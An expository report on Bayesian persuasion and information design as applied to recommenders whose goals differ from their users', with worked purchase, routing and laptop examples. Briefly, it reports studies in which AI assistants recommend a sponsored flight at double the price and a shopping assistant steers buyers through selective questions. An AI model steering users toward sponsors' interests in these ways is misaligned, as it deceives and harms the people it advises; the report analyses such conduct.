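# When a recommender's interests differ from those of the agents who follow it

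## Recommenders, agents and how their interests diverge

A recommender is a system that suggests actions or items, and an agent is whoever receives the suggestion and decides what to do about it. The recommender can only influence that decision. Route planners suggest roads, online shops rank products, media feeds pick the next video, and AI assistants answer questions about which laptop to buy. The agent is usually a person but can also be a program that shops or books on a person's behalf.

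Most recommenders have somewhat different objectives from the agents they advise. The company behind a recommender may earn a commission on each sale, sell advertising alongside videos, or consider the interests of thousands of other customers. Economists study this problem as "persuasion" and "information design", and computer scientists encounter it when they build recommender systems. Both groups ask how much such a recommender can influence an agent's choices, and when the agent still does best by following the advice.

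### A purchase, and the terms that describe it

Suppose a shopper is looking at a product that is either good or bad. The product's quality is the *state*, the fact that determines which action is best. The shopper doesn't know the state but starts with a *prior*, the probabilities an agent gives to the possible states before any recommendation arrives. Here the prior is 0.3 for good and 0.7 for bad.

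*Utility* is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome. Buying gives the agent +1 if the product is good and −1 if it is bad, and not buying gives 0. An agent who is unsure whether the product is good multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. The recommender's utility is 1 if the agent buys, whether the product is good or bad, and 0 otherwise.

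A *recommendation rule* gives the probability that the recommender sends each recommendation in each state. For example, a rule might be to recommend buying whenever the product is good, and one time in seven when it is bad. The literature usually calls such a rule a signalling scheme, but Bergemann and Morris (2019) call it a decision rule in *Information Design*, a survey of the economic theory. They point out that a recommender can have such a rule without knowing the state. A doctor who orders a diagnostic test doesn't know the patient's condition, but the choice of test determines how the result depends on that condition.

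The purchase is a retail version of a courtroom example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The prosecutor earns 1 from a conviction regardless of the facts. The judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge's payoffs differ slightly from the shopper's, but the judge convicts and the shopper buys at the same point, once the probability reaches one half.

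In this example, the shopper and the recommender both gain from a sale when the product is good. Their interests conflict only in the other 70 percent of cases.

### What four kinds of recommender optimise

Route planners are the mildest case. According to Google's help page for Maps, the app recommends the fastest route when its setting for fuel-efficient routes is off, and the most fuel-efficient route when the setting is on, provided the arrival time is roughly the same. Drivers mostly want to arrive soon, and perhaps to save on petrol, so both options match their interests fairly closely, though neither takes much account of the effect on other drivers.

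A shop's interests differ more from those of its customers. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) describes "transaction-oriented" recommenders that optimise conversion (the share of visits that end in a purchase), revenue or the likelihood of a sale. The shopper wants, for example, a light laptop with a long battery life, and is sometimes better off buying nothing, which counts as a failure on all of those metrics.

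Media feeds belong to Sun's other class, the "content-oriented" recommenders, which optimise clicks, viewing time or sometimes a measure of satisfaction. Viewers want to be entertained or to learn something, but they may also want to stop watching in time to get enough sleep. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, argues that operators favour metrics like clicks and time spent because they are easy to measure, but that these metrics match users' interests only imperfectly. His framework therefore gives the recommender, the user and society separate utility functions.

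The commercial motive is newer and harder to see with an AI assistant. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The same paper describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when gently nudged to. Other things being equal, someone who asks for a flight presumably wants the cheaper one.

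A recommender can also bias a user's choice through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that asks about the attribute on which a favoured product happens to excel. Even if the user answers truthfully and the assistant ranks products faithfully on those answers, the user may end up with the worse product because the assistant never asked about what mattered most. The paper demonstrates this with synthetic shoppers, so it shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often real people end up worse off.

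When a program chooses on a person's behalf, its utility is a stand-in for the person's. In Sun's example, a person wants a light laptop and the program translates this into "under 1.2 kg, at least 16 hours of battery". A recommendation can then satisfy the program's utility but not the person's, and even a perfectly honest shop can't fix that mismatch.

### Payoffs, horizons and scope

The recommender and the agent disagree for different reasons in these cases. The most familiar reason is that the same event gives them different payoffs, as when the recommender earns a commission. This is the only source of disagreement in the purchase example, where the recommender earns 1 and the agent loses 1 if the agent buys a bad product. Similarly, an hour of viewing that the viewer regrets can bring in as much advertising money as an hour well spent.

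Interests can also diverge when nobody earns a commission, because the recommender looks further ahead than the agents do. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, considers agents who arrive one after another, choose between two actions of unknown value, and report the result to everyone who comes later. The first agent takes the action with the higher prior average. If the result beats the prior average of the other action, every later agent repeats the choice, and the other action is never tried, even if it is far better.

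Suppose restaurant A is known to be worth 0.6 to any diner, while the untested restaurant B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 and so is worth 0.5 on average. A diner who tries B gives up 0.1 in expectation. If 100 later diners learn the result, there is an even chance that each gains 0.4 by switching to B, for a total expected gain of 20. A recommender whose goal is to benefit all 101 diners would therefore want someone to try B, but a diner who eats out only once would choose A. This conflict arises even though Slivkins assumes that the recommender's goal is well aligned with social welfare. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) describes the same tension between a system's goal of learning and users' desire for the best option now.

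The remaining source of divergence is scope. The recommender may care about a group whose members affect each other at the same moment, while the agent cares about one member of it. Road traffic is the standard example. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) notes that navigation tools typically minimise each driver's own travel time, and contrasts this with the "system optimal" assignment, which minimises total travel time over the whole network. The two can differ greatly. In simulations of three cities, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) found that when many vehicles follow the apps, traffic crowds onto fewer roads.

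A planner with a wider scope would send some drivers another way. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's test of this on real traffic. For six months in ten large US cities, Maps alternated day by day between its usual algorithm and one that steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. Although the change altered the recommended route on fewer than 2 percent of observed trips, median speeds rose by around 2 percent on the targeted segments and by about 0.35 percent over all affected segments, including those that took the extra cars. The engineers picked detours with travel times similar to the original route, so the experiment doesn't show whether drivers would accept a detour that added ten minutes.

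Real systems combine these interests. A shop can use one ranking to earn commissions, test new products on today's customers and keep its sellers. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), the longer version of Google's research agenda *Recommender Ecosystems*, argues that the incentives of users, creators and vendors will rarely be fully aligned outside the most trivial systems, so any recommender has to trade them off.

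### Three yardsticks

Whether a recommendation works against the user's interests depends on which of three comparisons is used, but people often make this claim without specifying one.

The *uninformed benchmark* is the agent's expected payoff from choosing on its prior alone. For the shopper, buying on the prior is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. Not buying is worth 0, so the shopper doesn't buy and the benchmark is 0.

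The *informed benchmark* is what the agent would get on average from a recommender that shared its objective. Such a recommender would recommend the product when it is good and advise against it when it is bad. The shopper would buy 30 percent of the time and gain 1 each time, so the benchmark is 0.3.

The rule with the one-in-seven exception falls between them. It recommends all the good products (probability 0.3) and a seventh of the bad ones (probability 0.1). A shopper who follows it gains 0.3 and loses 0.1.

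| What happens | Agent's average payoff | Recommender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation; the agent doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| "Buy" only when the product is good; the agent follows | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Buy" when good, and one time in seven when bad; the agent follows | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "Buy" every time; the agent follows blindly | −0.4 | 1 |

Whether the rule in the third row works against the shopper depends on the benchmark. The shopper is 0.2 better off than with no recommender (the uninformed benchmark) but 0.1 worse off than under the informed benchmark, and that 0.1 is exactly what the recommender gains over honest advice. A seller defending the rule will cite the first comparison and a consumer advocate the second, and both will be arithmetically correct. Only the rule in the last row works against the shopper by both benchmarks.

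The third yardstick is the *best outcome for the whole group*, the highest total utility that any set of recommendations could give the agents. It matters whenever one agent's choice affects another's. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Recommender Ecosystems*, illustrate it with eight users and two content creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. If the recommender sends all users to their favourite, the second creator gets three users and leaves, and those three then have only the first creator. If it sends one of the five who is nearly indifferent between the creators to the second, each creator gets four users and both stay.

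The paper assigns no utilities here, so the following values are illustrative. A favourite creator is worth 1 to any user, the second creator is worth 0.9 to the nearly indifferent user, and the first creator is worth 0.2 to each of the three stranded users. Once the second creator has gone, the favourites-only policy yields a total utility of 5 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.6 per period. Moving the nearly indifferent user to the second creator yields 4 × 1 + 0.9 + 3 × 1 = 7.9.

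How good that one user's recommendation looks depends on the benchmark. If the user would never have found either creator without help, 0.9 is a large improvement on the uninformed benchmark. It falls 0.1 short of the informed benchmark, because a recommender working only for this user would have delivered 1. The best outcome for the group requires exactly this recommendation. The favourites-only policy, by contrast, gives each user the personally best suggestion in the first period but leaves the group 2.3 per period worse off afterwards.

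"Best for the group" also depends on who belongs to the group and how one adds up their utilities, as Boutilier and colleagues stress. Here the group means only the agents, because counting the recommender's income would hide a transfer that the shopper in the purchase example has reason to complain about. Each bad sale would add 1 for the recommender and subtract 1 for the shopper, so the total would be 0.6 whether the recommender pushed every bad product or none.

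### Which theory applies

No single theory covers all these cases. Which one fits a given recommender depends on the answers to five questions.

Obedience, the condition under which following the recommendation is the agent's best choice, assumes that the agent knows the recommender's rule. A shopper who knows about the one-in-seven exception can work out that a recommended product is good with probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so buying is sensible. If the rule is instead "buy every time", a shopper who knows it learns nothing from the recommendation and doesn't buy, while one who takes the advice as honest ends up in the bottom row of the table.

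In Bergemann and Morris's timeline, the recommender commits to a rule before the state is realised and keeps to it afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, but the law obliges him to report the full outcome. A shop with bad stock to sell has no such obligation and has good reason to depart from its earlier rule. Advice without commitment needs a separate theory, which economists call cheap talk.

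If a driver's best road depends on where the other drivers go, so does the value of following a recommendation. Each driver then has to consider whether the others will follow their own recommendations.

Every calculation above assumed that the agent's preferences, and so the +1 and the −1, were fixed. Boutilier and colleagues observe that users often arrive without fully formed preferences and that the recommender may influence how those preferences form. If a feed changes what a viewer enjoys, someone has to decide whether to score the result by the old tastes or the new ones, because the three yardsticks don't determine which to use.

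Finally, a recommender may make the agent's other options harder to reach. Kamenica (2019) separates three ways of influencing a choice: changing the incentives, making an action easier to carry out, and providing information. Theories of persuasion deal only with information, but real shop pages do more than inform. Sun lists visual hierarchy and time-limited promotions among the ways platforms drive sales. If the better product is on the ninth page of results, a shopper may choose the top one without believing anything in particular about its quality.

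## The condition under which an agent does best to follow

Obedience has to hold for each recommendation that the recommender might send, and it can be written as a set of inequalities.

Write m for the recommended action, a′ for some other available action, θ for the state and u for the agent's utility. A recommendation rule satisfies obedience if, for every m and every a′,

Σ prior(θ) × P(m | θ) × [u(m, θ) − u(a′, θ)] ≥ 0,

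where the sum runs over all states θ. Here P(m | θ) is the probability, under the rule, that the recommender sends m in state θ. Multiplying it by the prior gives the probability that the state is θ and the agent hears m. The bracket is what the agent gains in state θ by doing m instead of a′, and it is negative if a′ would have been better.

The agent's updated beliefs don't appear explicitly, but we can recover them by dividing the whole sum by the total probability of hearing m. By Bayes' rule, each weight then becomes the probability of θ given m. The divisor is the same positive number for every state, so the division doesn't change the sum's sign. Bergemann and Morris also note that the agent's belief after hearing m is the same whether it then follows or disobeys, which is why the same weights apply to both actions.

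### The limit in the purchase example

Suppose the recommender always says "buy" when the product is good and says it with probability q when the product is bad. Since the prior is 0.3 for good, the shopper hears "buy" about a good product with probability 0.3 and about a bad one with probability 0.7q. Buying gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so obedience requires

0.3 − 0.7q ≥ 0, which means q ≤ 3/7.

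The condition must also hold for "don't buy." The shopper hears that recommendation only about bad products and avoids a loss of 1 each time by following it, so the sum is 0.7(1 − q), which is never negative.

| q | Chance of hearing "buy" | Chance that a recommended product is good | Average payoff from following | Obedient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | yes |
| 1/7 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.20 | yes |
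| 3/7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | yes, just |
| 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.46 | −0.05 | no |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 | no |

When q is exactly 3/7, the shopper is indifferent between buying and not buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent agent does what the sender prefers, but a recommender that doesn't want to rely on this can set q slightly lower. If q is any higher than 3/7, say one half, a shopper who knows this ignores the recommendation, and the recommender sells nothing, not even the good products.

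The limit on q, the share of bad cases in which the recommender says to act, depends on the prior and the stakes. When an agent chooses between acting and doing nothing, q can be at most (chance of good × gain) / (chance of bad × loss), or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, apply the same reasoning to a regulator who wants depositors to stay with their bank. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent, and staying costs the depositor 1 if it is insolvent. If staying with a solvent bank is worth 0.9, the regulator can say "stay" in up to 90 percent of the insolvent cases and the depositor will still follow. The closer an agent already is to doing what the recommender wants, the more often the recommender can mislead it.

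### Why it is enough to study recommendations

Real recommenders usually show star ratings, reviews and badges, not just "buy" or "don't buy". The obedience condition still applies, because any policy for giving out information leads to the same choices as some rule that recommends actions directly.

For example, a shop has 1,000 products, 300 good and 700 bad. Shoppers know how its ratings relate to quality. It rates the products as follows.

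| Rating | Good products | Bad products | Total payoff from buying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 200 | 30 | +170 |
| Four stars | 100 | 70 | +30 |
| Three stars | 0 | 600 | −600 |

Shoppers buy at five or four stars and not at three. Suppose the shop replaces the two higher ratings with "buy" and the lowest with "don't buy", which is the one-in-seven rule. Shoppers then hear "buy" about 300 good products and 100 bad ones. They still gain by following, because the gains from the two higher ratings add up to 170 + 30 = 200. Every product that sold before still sells.

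The same steps work for any set of messages. The sender can work out what the agent does after each message and send the name of that action instead. After each message that led to action m, m was at least as good for the agent as any alternative. Adding up these inequalities shows that m is still at least as good when the agent is told only "m". Kamenica and Gentzkow call such a policy "straightforward" and prove that the sender loses nothing by using only straightforward policies.

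The list of actions has to cover everything the shopper would have used the stars for. If five stars would lead someone to buy two of a product and four stars only one, "buy two" has to be a separate action. Otherwise, merging the two ratings into one message loses information that would have affected the shopper's choice.

This is a case of the *revelation principle*, which economists developed during the 1970s and Myerson (1982) put in a very general form in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, extended it to agents who already have some information and may receive more. They characterised every outcome that can then arise, calling each a Bayes correlated equilibrium. With a single agent, a Bayes correlated equilibrium is a rule that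 satisfies obedience.

A committed recommender can bring about any obedient rule, and no source of information can lead an agent who understands it to make choices that violate obedience. Even without knowing what a shopper has read, an economist can therefore conclude that a shopper with this prior and these payoffs buys at most three bad products in seven. Bergemann and Morris call this use of the theory metaphorical because it doesn't require an actual designer.

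Their survey lists the conditions behind the argument: the recommender can use any rule it likes at no cost, nobody else designs the agent's information, and the interaction happens only once. A shop that can't tell good products from bad, or that competes with a review site, has fewer options than the theory allows.

### The recommender's problem as a linear programme

Once every policy is a rule for recommending actions, the recommender only has to choose the probabilities P(m | θ). The recommender's average payoff is a sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, and the obedience inequalities constrain sums of the same kind. Maximising the payoff is therefore a *linear programme*, which standard software can solve even with thousands of unknowns. With 10 actions and 100 states, there are 1,000 probabilities to choose, 90 obedience inequalities, and 100 equations that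 make the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

The purchase example is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability of "buy" when the product is good, which was 1 until now. Obedience for "buy" becomes 0.7q ≤ 0.3p, and obedience for "don't buy" then holds automatically. On a graph with q on one axis and p on the other, the obedient rules form a triangle with these corners:

- p = 0 and q = 0: the recommender never says "buy", and the shopper learns nothing.
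- p = 1 and q = 0: the recommender says "buy" for exactly the good products.
- p = 1 and q = 3/7: the recommender also says "buy" for as many bad products as obedience allows.

A linear programme always has a solution at a corner. A recommender that earns 1 per sale picks the last corner. A recommender that shares the shopper's utility picks the honest corner, as does one that earns 1 per sale but pays more than 1 for every bad product it sells, for example because customers return it. The triangle is the same for all three recommenders because it depends only on the shopper's prior and utility.

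### A floor under the agent's payoff

Obedience compares actions after the agent has heard a recommendation. It also implies that, on average, having a recommender does not hurt an agent who follows an obedient rule, because the agent does at least as well as its uninformed benchmark.

To prove this, pick any fixed action a′ and add up the obedience inequalities for a′ over all the recommendations m. (When m is a′ itself, the inequality is just 0 ≥ 0.) The result is

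Σ prior(θ) × P(m | θ) × u(m, θ) ≥ Σ prior(θ) × P(m | θ) × u(a′, θ),

where both sums now run over all recommendations as well as all states. The left side is the agent's average payoff from following every recommendation. On the right, the utility doesn't depend on m. The recommender always sends exactly one recommendation, counting silence as one, so in each state the probabilities P(m | θ) add up to 1. The right side therefore reduces to Σ prior(θ) × u(a′, θ), which is what the agent would get by doing a′ every time without a recommender.

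Following is thus worth at least as much as any fixed action, including the one the agent would have chosen on its prior, whose payoff is the uninformed benchmark. For the shopper, following is at least as good as never buying if 0.3 − 0.7q ≥ 0. It is at least as good as always buying if 0.3 − 0.7q ≥ −0.4, which is a weaker requirement.

With only two actions, the converse also holds, so the rule is obedient if following it beats both "always buy" and "never buy". This can fail with three actions. For example, suppose the shopper can also choose a trial pack, worth 0.8 if the product is good and −0.5 if it is bad. Without a recommender, the shopper still buys nothing, because the trial pack's expected value under the prior is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.11.

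Suppose the recommender says "buy the full product" for every good product and two in seven bad ones. Following is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is above the floor. But a shopper who hears "buy" and buys the trial pack instead gets 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.14, so the rule isn't obedient. The trial pack lowers the limit on q from 3/7 to 6/35, or about 0.17. Better alternatives therefore protect the agent even if it never uses them. Bergemann and Morris get a similar effect when they let the firm in their main example invest a small amount rather than all or nothing.

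The floor is a weak guarantee. At q = 3/7, the recommendations are informative, raising the chance that a product is good from 0.3 to 0.5, but the shopper's average payoff is still 0, the same as with no recommender and 0.3 below the informed benchmark.

A recommender withholds information only because its objective differs from the agent's, not because of the obedience condition. Bergemann and Morris note in *Static Information Design* (2016) that a designer with a single agent and the same objective as that agent would always give full information.

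The floor is also an average over states. Under the one-in-seven rule, a shopper facing a bad product loses 1/7 on average but would have lost nothing without the recommender. Gains on good products make up for this if the same person shops many times. If "bad" instead means "unsuitable for this particular buyer", the losses and gains may fall on different people.

### When the agent has private information

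So far the recommender has known everything the shopper knows. Suppose instead that a friend has tried the product and gives the shopper a verdict that is right 80 percent of the time, and the recommender doesn't know the verdict. Without a recommender, the shopper now buys only after a favourable verdict, which is worth 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10. The proof of the floor applies separately after each verdict, so the floor rises from 0 to 0.10.

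If the recommender also knows the verdict, it can say "buy" every time the verdict is favourable, since the shopper would buy anyway. A product is good but gets an unfavourable verdict with probability 0.06, and is bad and gets one with probability 0.56, so the recommender can say "buy" for at most 3 in 28 of those bad products. In total the shopper buys at most two sevenths of the bad products, down from three sevenths.

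If the friend's verdict were right 70 percent of the time or less, the limit would stay at 3/7, because the shopper wouldn't strictly gain by buying after either verdict. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern in their investment example, where weak private information leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged and stronger information shrinks it.

The recommender is more constrained if it has to ask the shopper for the friend's verdict, because the shopper may lie. Under the rule just described, a shopper with a favourable verdict always hears "buy" and learns nothing. If that shopper claimed that the friend disliked the product, the advice would screen out most bad products, and the shopper's average payoff would rise from 0.10 to 0.225.

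To remove this temptation, the recommender has to give worse advice to people who report an unfavourable verdict. If it wants to sell as many bad products as possible, its best rule is to say "buy" to them for 4/9 of the good products and 1/21 of the bad ones. The lie is then worth 0.24 × 4/9 − 0.14 × 1/21 = 0.10, the same as telling the truth. The recommender now sells only 5/21 of the bad products, or about 24 percent. But shoppers whose friend was wrong about a good product often miss it, because the recommender can't help them without making the lie attractive to others.

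In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes the general problem using a trustworthy mediator who collects private reports and then recommends actions. Economists call the problem of getting people to report honestly *adverse selection* and the problem of getting them to act as recommended *moral hazard*. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest and obedient.

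The condition must cover honesty and obedience together, because an agent can lie first and then disobey. For example, a shop sells laptops from two brands, X and Y, and only the shop knows which brand has a battery fault this year. Travellers want a light laptop and gamers want a powerful one. A sound laptop is worth 1 to a buyer if it is the right kind and 0.4 if it is the wrong kind, and a faulty laptop is worth 0. The shop earns more on brand X, so it tells every traveller to buy the light laptop from X. It tells gamers to buy the powerful laptop from whichever brand is sound.

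| What a traveller does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly and follows | 0.5 |
| Reports honestly and buys the light laptop from Y instead | 0.5 |
| Claims to be a gamer and follows | 0.4 |
| Claims to be a gamer, then buys the light laptop from the brand recommended | 1 |

Neither lying nor disobeying helps the traveller on its own, but doing both doubles the payoff. Lying gets the traveller the advice meant for gamers, which identifies the sound brand, and disobeying lets the traveller use that information to buy a different laptop from the one recommended. The shop can't hide the sound brand from travellers while revealing it to gamers unless it has another way to tell them apart.

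The full condition therefore requires that an agent do at least as well by reporting honestly and following the advice as by any combination of a false report and a plan for acting on the advice it produces. Bergemann and Morris show that these combinations add no further restriction in their example with one agent, two states and two actions, but that they do once the agent has a third action.

Myerson's version of the revelation argument also covers lying. If an arrangement leads people to lie in their reports and depart from the advice they get, a mediator can instead ask for the truth, work out what lies each person would have told and what the original arrangement would then have advised, and recommend what each person would have done in response. Anyone who could gain by deceiving this mediator could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original arrangement, which is impossible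 if that arrangement was in equilibrium.

Some recommenders can't ask readers what kind they are. A product page, for example, can only publish advice for every kind of reader at once, such as "good for travel, too slow for games". Bergemann and Morris find that the recommender does no worse this way when there are two states and two actions. With more actions it can do worse, because each reader also sees the advice meant for others and may learn something from it.

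### What the inequality takes for granted

The agent can calculate the sum only if it knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out a timeline in which the receiver sees which rule the sender has chosen before any message arrives. Few shoppers, however, have seen an online shop's ranking formula.

Both sides must also share the same, correct prior. A shopper who believes that 45 percent of products are good, when only 30 percent are, wouldn't buy unaided but would accept a rule with q as high as 9/11. At that q, the shopper would lose 0.27 on average. The recommender can also be mistaken. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, although the judge does. A shop in the same position that sets q at 3/7 sells nothing if the true prior is 0.25, because shoppers then accept a q of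 at most 1/3.

Even an agent who knows the rule and the prior has to combine them correctly. Little's (2023) overview of formal models of persuasion is limited to receivers who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. A shopper who forgets that bad products outnumber good ones and treats the two as equally common would follow the recommender at any q below 1.

The floor also holds only if the agent's alternatives stay as good as they were without the recommender. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot change the receiver's payoffs. Suppose the shopper could previously have found a different product with a certain payoff of 0.2, but the shop's new app makes it impossible to find. Buying nothing is now the best alternative, so a rule with q = 3/7 is obedient and leaves the shopper with 0. The shopper is right to follow the rule given the remaining options, but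 is still 0.2 worse off than before the app existed.

Finally, the agent's payoff must not depend on what the recommender tells other people. If it does, as on a crowded road, a′ may be worth less when everyone else has a recommender than when nobody does. Each driver may then do best to follow, while all of them end up worse off than when nobody had a recommender.

The assumption that the agent knows the recommender's rule is the easiest to break. A shopper who mistakes a recommender that always says "buy" for an honest one uses P(buy | bad) = 0 in the sum, when the true value is 1. The shopper then expects to gain 1 from every purchase, but the true average is −0.4.

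Smaller errors do less damage but are harder to notice. A shopper who believes that q is 1/7 when it is really 1/2 loses only 0.05 on average. A recommender that praises every product is easy to catch, since an honest one would recommend only 30 percent of them. To tell 1/7 from 1/2, the shopper has to notice that the recommender praises 65 percent of products instead of 40, or that over half of the recommended products turn out bad instead of a quarter. A frequent customer could keep track of this, but someone buying a first laptop has no such record.

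## Persuasion by a recommender that commits to a rule

A recommender can rule out these misunderstandings by fixing its rule in advance, if shoppers know the rule and know it won't change. The obedience inequalities then determine which rules shoppers will follow, and the recommender can choose the one that suits it best. Economists call this choice *Bayesian persuasion*. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver knows the rule before the message arrives, and the sender can't alter or hide the message afterwards.

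### Beliefs must average to the prior

Every message leaves the shopper with a new probability that the product is good, called a *posterior*. Honest advice produces a posterior of 1 with probability 0.3 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.7. The one-in-seven rule produces 0.75 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Under these and all other rules, the posteriors average to the prior, 0.3. A recommender therefore can't make a correctly reasoning shopper more optimistic on average, and any message that raises the shopper's estimate must be offset by another that lowers it.

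Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some rule produces it, and we can compute that rule from

P(m | θ) = (posterior probability of θ after m) × (probability of sending m) / prior(θ).

The recommender can therefore choose the beliefs it would like shoppers to hold, and work out the rule afterwards.

### The concave envelope

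A graph can show the shopper's belief that the product is good on the horizontal axis and the recommender's payoff on the vertical axis. The shopper buys once the belief reaches 0.5, so the payoff is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. Without any information, the belief stays at 0.3 and the recommender earns 0.

A rule with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph. Its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior of 0.3. The best line runs from belief 0 (payoff 0) to belief 0.5 (payoff 1) and has a height of 0.6 at the prior. The best heights for all possible priors form the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the original graph. Here it equals twice the prior up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that.

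The posterior must be 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4 so that its mean is 0.3. The formula then gives P(buy | bad) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, the same corner as in the linear programme. Sales double from 0.3 under honest advice to 0.6.

Plotted on the same graph, the shopper's payoff is 0 up to a belief of 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both posteriors are on the flat part, so the shopper's average payoff at q = 3/7 is 0. Under this rule, the shopper gets none of the 0.3 that honest advice would have been worth.

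Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this solution are general. First, the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least in every state only when certain that it's the right one, so the shopper never passes up a good product. Second, apart from some special cases, a receiver who is unsure of the state is indifferent between two actions. They describe a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car isn't for them. This makes the salesman credible to the remaining customers, who end up just willing to buy, and the dealer captures all of the customers' gains.

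Indifference doesn't always leave the agent with nothing. An alternative can protect the agent, but how well it does so depends on whether the recommender profits from it too. The earlier shopper could also buy a trial pack, worth 0.8 if the product is good and −0.5 if it is bad, and so prefers the full product only once the belief reaches 5/7. A recommender that earns money only on the full product sells it in 42 percent of cases, and the shopper gains 0.18 on average. The shopper will accept the trial pack at any belief from 5/13 to 5/7. If the recommender also earns a commission on the trial pack, and that commission is more than 7/13 of the full one, it does better by aiming for a belief of 5/13. It then sells trial packs in 78 percent of cases, and the shopper's average gain falls to 0.

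These results require commitment, an assumption that is easiest to defend when the receiver can watch the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow give as examples a public taste test for a soft drink and a limited trial version of software. Medical journals achieve something similar by requiring researchers to register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. If the sender cannot commit, the model still gives an upper bound on the sender's gain, because no other form of communication gives a larger one.

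### When persuasion pays, and when full disclosure does

Persuasion can help the sender only if there is some information the sender would want to share, given what the receiver would do by default. If such information exists and the receiver strictly prefers its default action at the prior, persuasion does help. When the receiver has finitely many actions, it is rarely exactly indifferent between its default action and another.

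In the purchase example, the recommender therefore gains from persuasion at any prior between 0 and 0.5. With a prior of 0.6 the shopper would buy anyway, so a recommender that earns money on every sale does best to reveal nothing. The shopper then gets 0.2, compared with 0.6 under honest advice.

The shape of the payoff graph also determines how much the sender reveals. If the graph curves upwards everywhere, a line between any two of its points lies above it, and the longest line is the best, so the sender spreads beliefs as far apart as possible by revealing everything. If the graph curves downwards everywhere, every such line lies below it, and the sender reveals nothing.

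Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. The politician wants to set a policy equal to ω, the socially best level. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme position and α measures how much the ideal depends on ω. Each side loses the squared distance between the policy and its own ideal. Apart from terms whose average is the same under every study, the lobbyist's payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate of ω. The lobbyist therefore funds a fully revealing study if α is above one half and no study if it is below.

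The extreme position ω* does not affect how much the lobbyist discloses. A lobbyist whose ideal is always far from the politician's will still disclose everything if that ideal moves closely enough with the facts, because the loss from the fixed part of the disagreement is the same whatever the study finds.

### Closer interests and private information

Advice can get better or worse as the recommender's interests get closer to the agent's. Suppose the manufacturer starts offering partial refunds, so that a bad product costs the shopper 0.5 instead of 1. The shopper is now more willing to buy, which is what the recommender wants. But the limit on q doubles to 6/7, so the shopper hears "buy" 90 percent of the time and still gains nothing on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that the effect of alignment is ambiguous because a sender gains more from informing a receiver who shares its interests,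 but also needs to tell that receiver less.

A penalty above 1 for each bad sale makes the recommender honest, as the linear programme showed, but a penalty below 1 doesn't change its rule. If a regulator fines it 0.9, the best rule is still q = 3/7 and the shopper still gets 0.

Agents do better if the recommender doesn't know what they want. Kolotilin, Li and colleagues study this problem. Suppose half the shoppers are like those in the example so far, and the other half are cautious and lose 3 from a bad product. Cautious shoppers buy only if they believe the product is good with probability at least 0.75. The recommender's payoff graph now has two steps, rising to 0.5 at a belief of 0.5 and to 1 at 0.75.

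The line to the second step is higher at the prior, so the recommender's best rule leaves a recommended product good with probability 0.75. This is the one-in-seven rule from the beginning of this report. Everyone follows it and sales are 0.4, whereas the 3/7 rule would lose the cautious shoppers and sell only 0.3. Cautious shoppers still gain nothing on average, but the others now gain 0.2 each. The others lose this gain if cautious shoppers are less than a third of the total, because the recommender then sells more by returning to the 3/7 rule.

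### A ceiling on what the agent can gain

When the agent makes many decisions at once, the recommender may not be able to capture all the value of the information. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI system that has access to a string of n bits (zeros and ones) and advises a person who does not. The person guesses every bit and scores 1 for each correct guess. The AI system scores 1 for each guess of "1", correct or not. For example, a shopper may want to judge each of n products correctly, while the shop wants the shopper to judge every product "good".

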